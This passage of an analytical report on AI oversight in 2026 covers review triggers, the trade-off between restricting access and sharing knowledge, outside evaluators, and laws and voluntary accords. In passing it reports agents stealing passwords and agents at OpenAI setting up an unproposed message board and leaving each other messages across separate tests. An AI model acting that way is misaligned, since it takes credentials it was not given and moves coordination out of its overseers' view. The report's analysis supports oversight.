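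Older industries had the same problem at a slower pace, as with the Nimrod, which acquired its dangerous combination over about twenty years. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state the conditions on which it depends and expire when they no longer hold. Major changes and serious incidents would trigger a new review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller ones. These measures are sensible, but someone still has to recognise that a change matters. For example, Boeing's engineers knew about the low-speed version of MCAS and did not think it called for a new assessment.

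The agents at OpenAI also changed their own situation by setting up a message board that no employee had proposed. A rule requiring review only of changes made by staff would not have covered it. Unexpected behaviour needs to trigger a review, as do new models and new software.

A good safety record is weaker evidence that an AI model is safe than it was for the space shuttle. NASA was wrong to treat earlier flights as proof that the O-rings were safe, but it was flying much the same design each time. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Barkett and colleagues therefore want separate evidence of safety for each generation of models. They concede that engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign.

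### Security and shared knowledge

The incidents of 2026 gave developers good reasons to restrict access. Agents had stolen passwords, and a model skilled at hacking would be valuable to a thief. But these restrictions also reduce the number of people who can connect one team's observations with another's.

The table gives a rough idea of the trade-off. It uses two invented figures: a 0.1 per cent chance that each person with access will leak something in a year, and a 1 per cent chance that the person will notice a particular dangerous connection.

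| People with access | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that somebody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 86% | Almost 100% |

On these figures, expanding access from 20 people to 200 adds a lot of insight, while expanding it from 200 to 2,000 adds little insight and many leaks. The calculation assumes that people notice things independently, but 200 people from one department would notice less than 200 from several. The figures therefore offer some support for Anthropic's promise to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees rather than nearly all of them, provided that those employees come from different teams.

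A dispute at OpenAI shows how security rules can discourage people from talking. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals could reduce the flow of information even if they were justified, because staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

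California's law on frontier developers protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but it does not list private evaluators among those recipients. Anthropic has addressed this more directly by encouraging employees to share information with the team at METR, a private evaluator, as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

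Companies also worry that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, so that a claim too dangerous to publish in full can still be checked independently. OpenAI's summer pilot used some of these precautions. The researchers had an escort and worked on company devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, and a summary was made public.

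That arrangement allowed flaws to be found while protecting OpenAI's secrets, but other developers learned little from it. Much of what they need to know is not very secret. On 5 July, for example, OpenAI's security leaders needed to hear roughly that "agents in separate tests are leaving each other messages", which includes no passwords or details of the model. Companies could restrict the technical details of a weakness while telling all their teams and all other developers what kind of weakness it was.

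### What developers had adopted by December 2026

Some of these practices had become law, some were signed promises, and others were only statements by companies.

| Status | Example | If a developer breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Illinois SB 315 and California's frontier AI law | The state can enforce it |
| Signed commitment | The White House accord of 29 September | No legal penalty |
| Contract | OpenAI's agreements with its assessors | The other party can object or withdraw |
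| Company statement | Amodei's and Altman's promises of employee-level access | Public criticism |

California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. The European Union's voluntary code is closer to the three lines of defence. Its signatories are expected to assign responsibility for owning, monitoring and overseeing risks, and to provide internal or external assurance that these arrangements work.

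The White House accord, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, goes further than California on outside assessment, but it is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. This is close to the three lines of defence with an outside audit added. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes reported problems, but the accord gives no named person the power to stop a training run. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage that leaves open whether to "codify these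 steps into laws or regulations" later.

Anthropic has come closer to its promise than OpenAI, at least on access. At Anthropic, METR's team has work laptops, office space and the right to publish, although the arrangement is too new to show whether the company will accept an embarrassing report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November and presented them as support for its commitments under the accord. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The three dismissed employees see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and intends to give Transluce about eight more weeks in early 2027, along with information on how test results affect its decisions to release a model.
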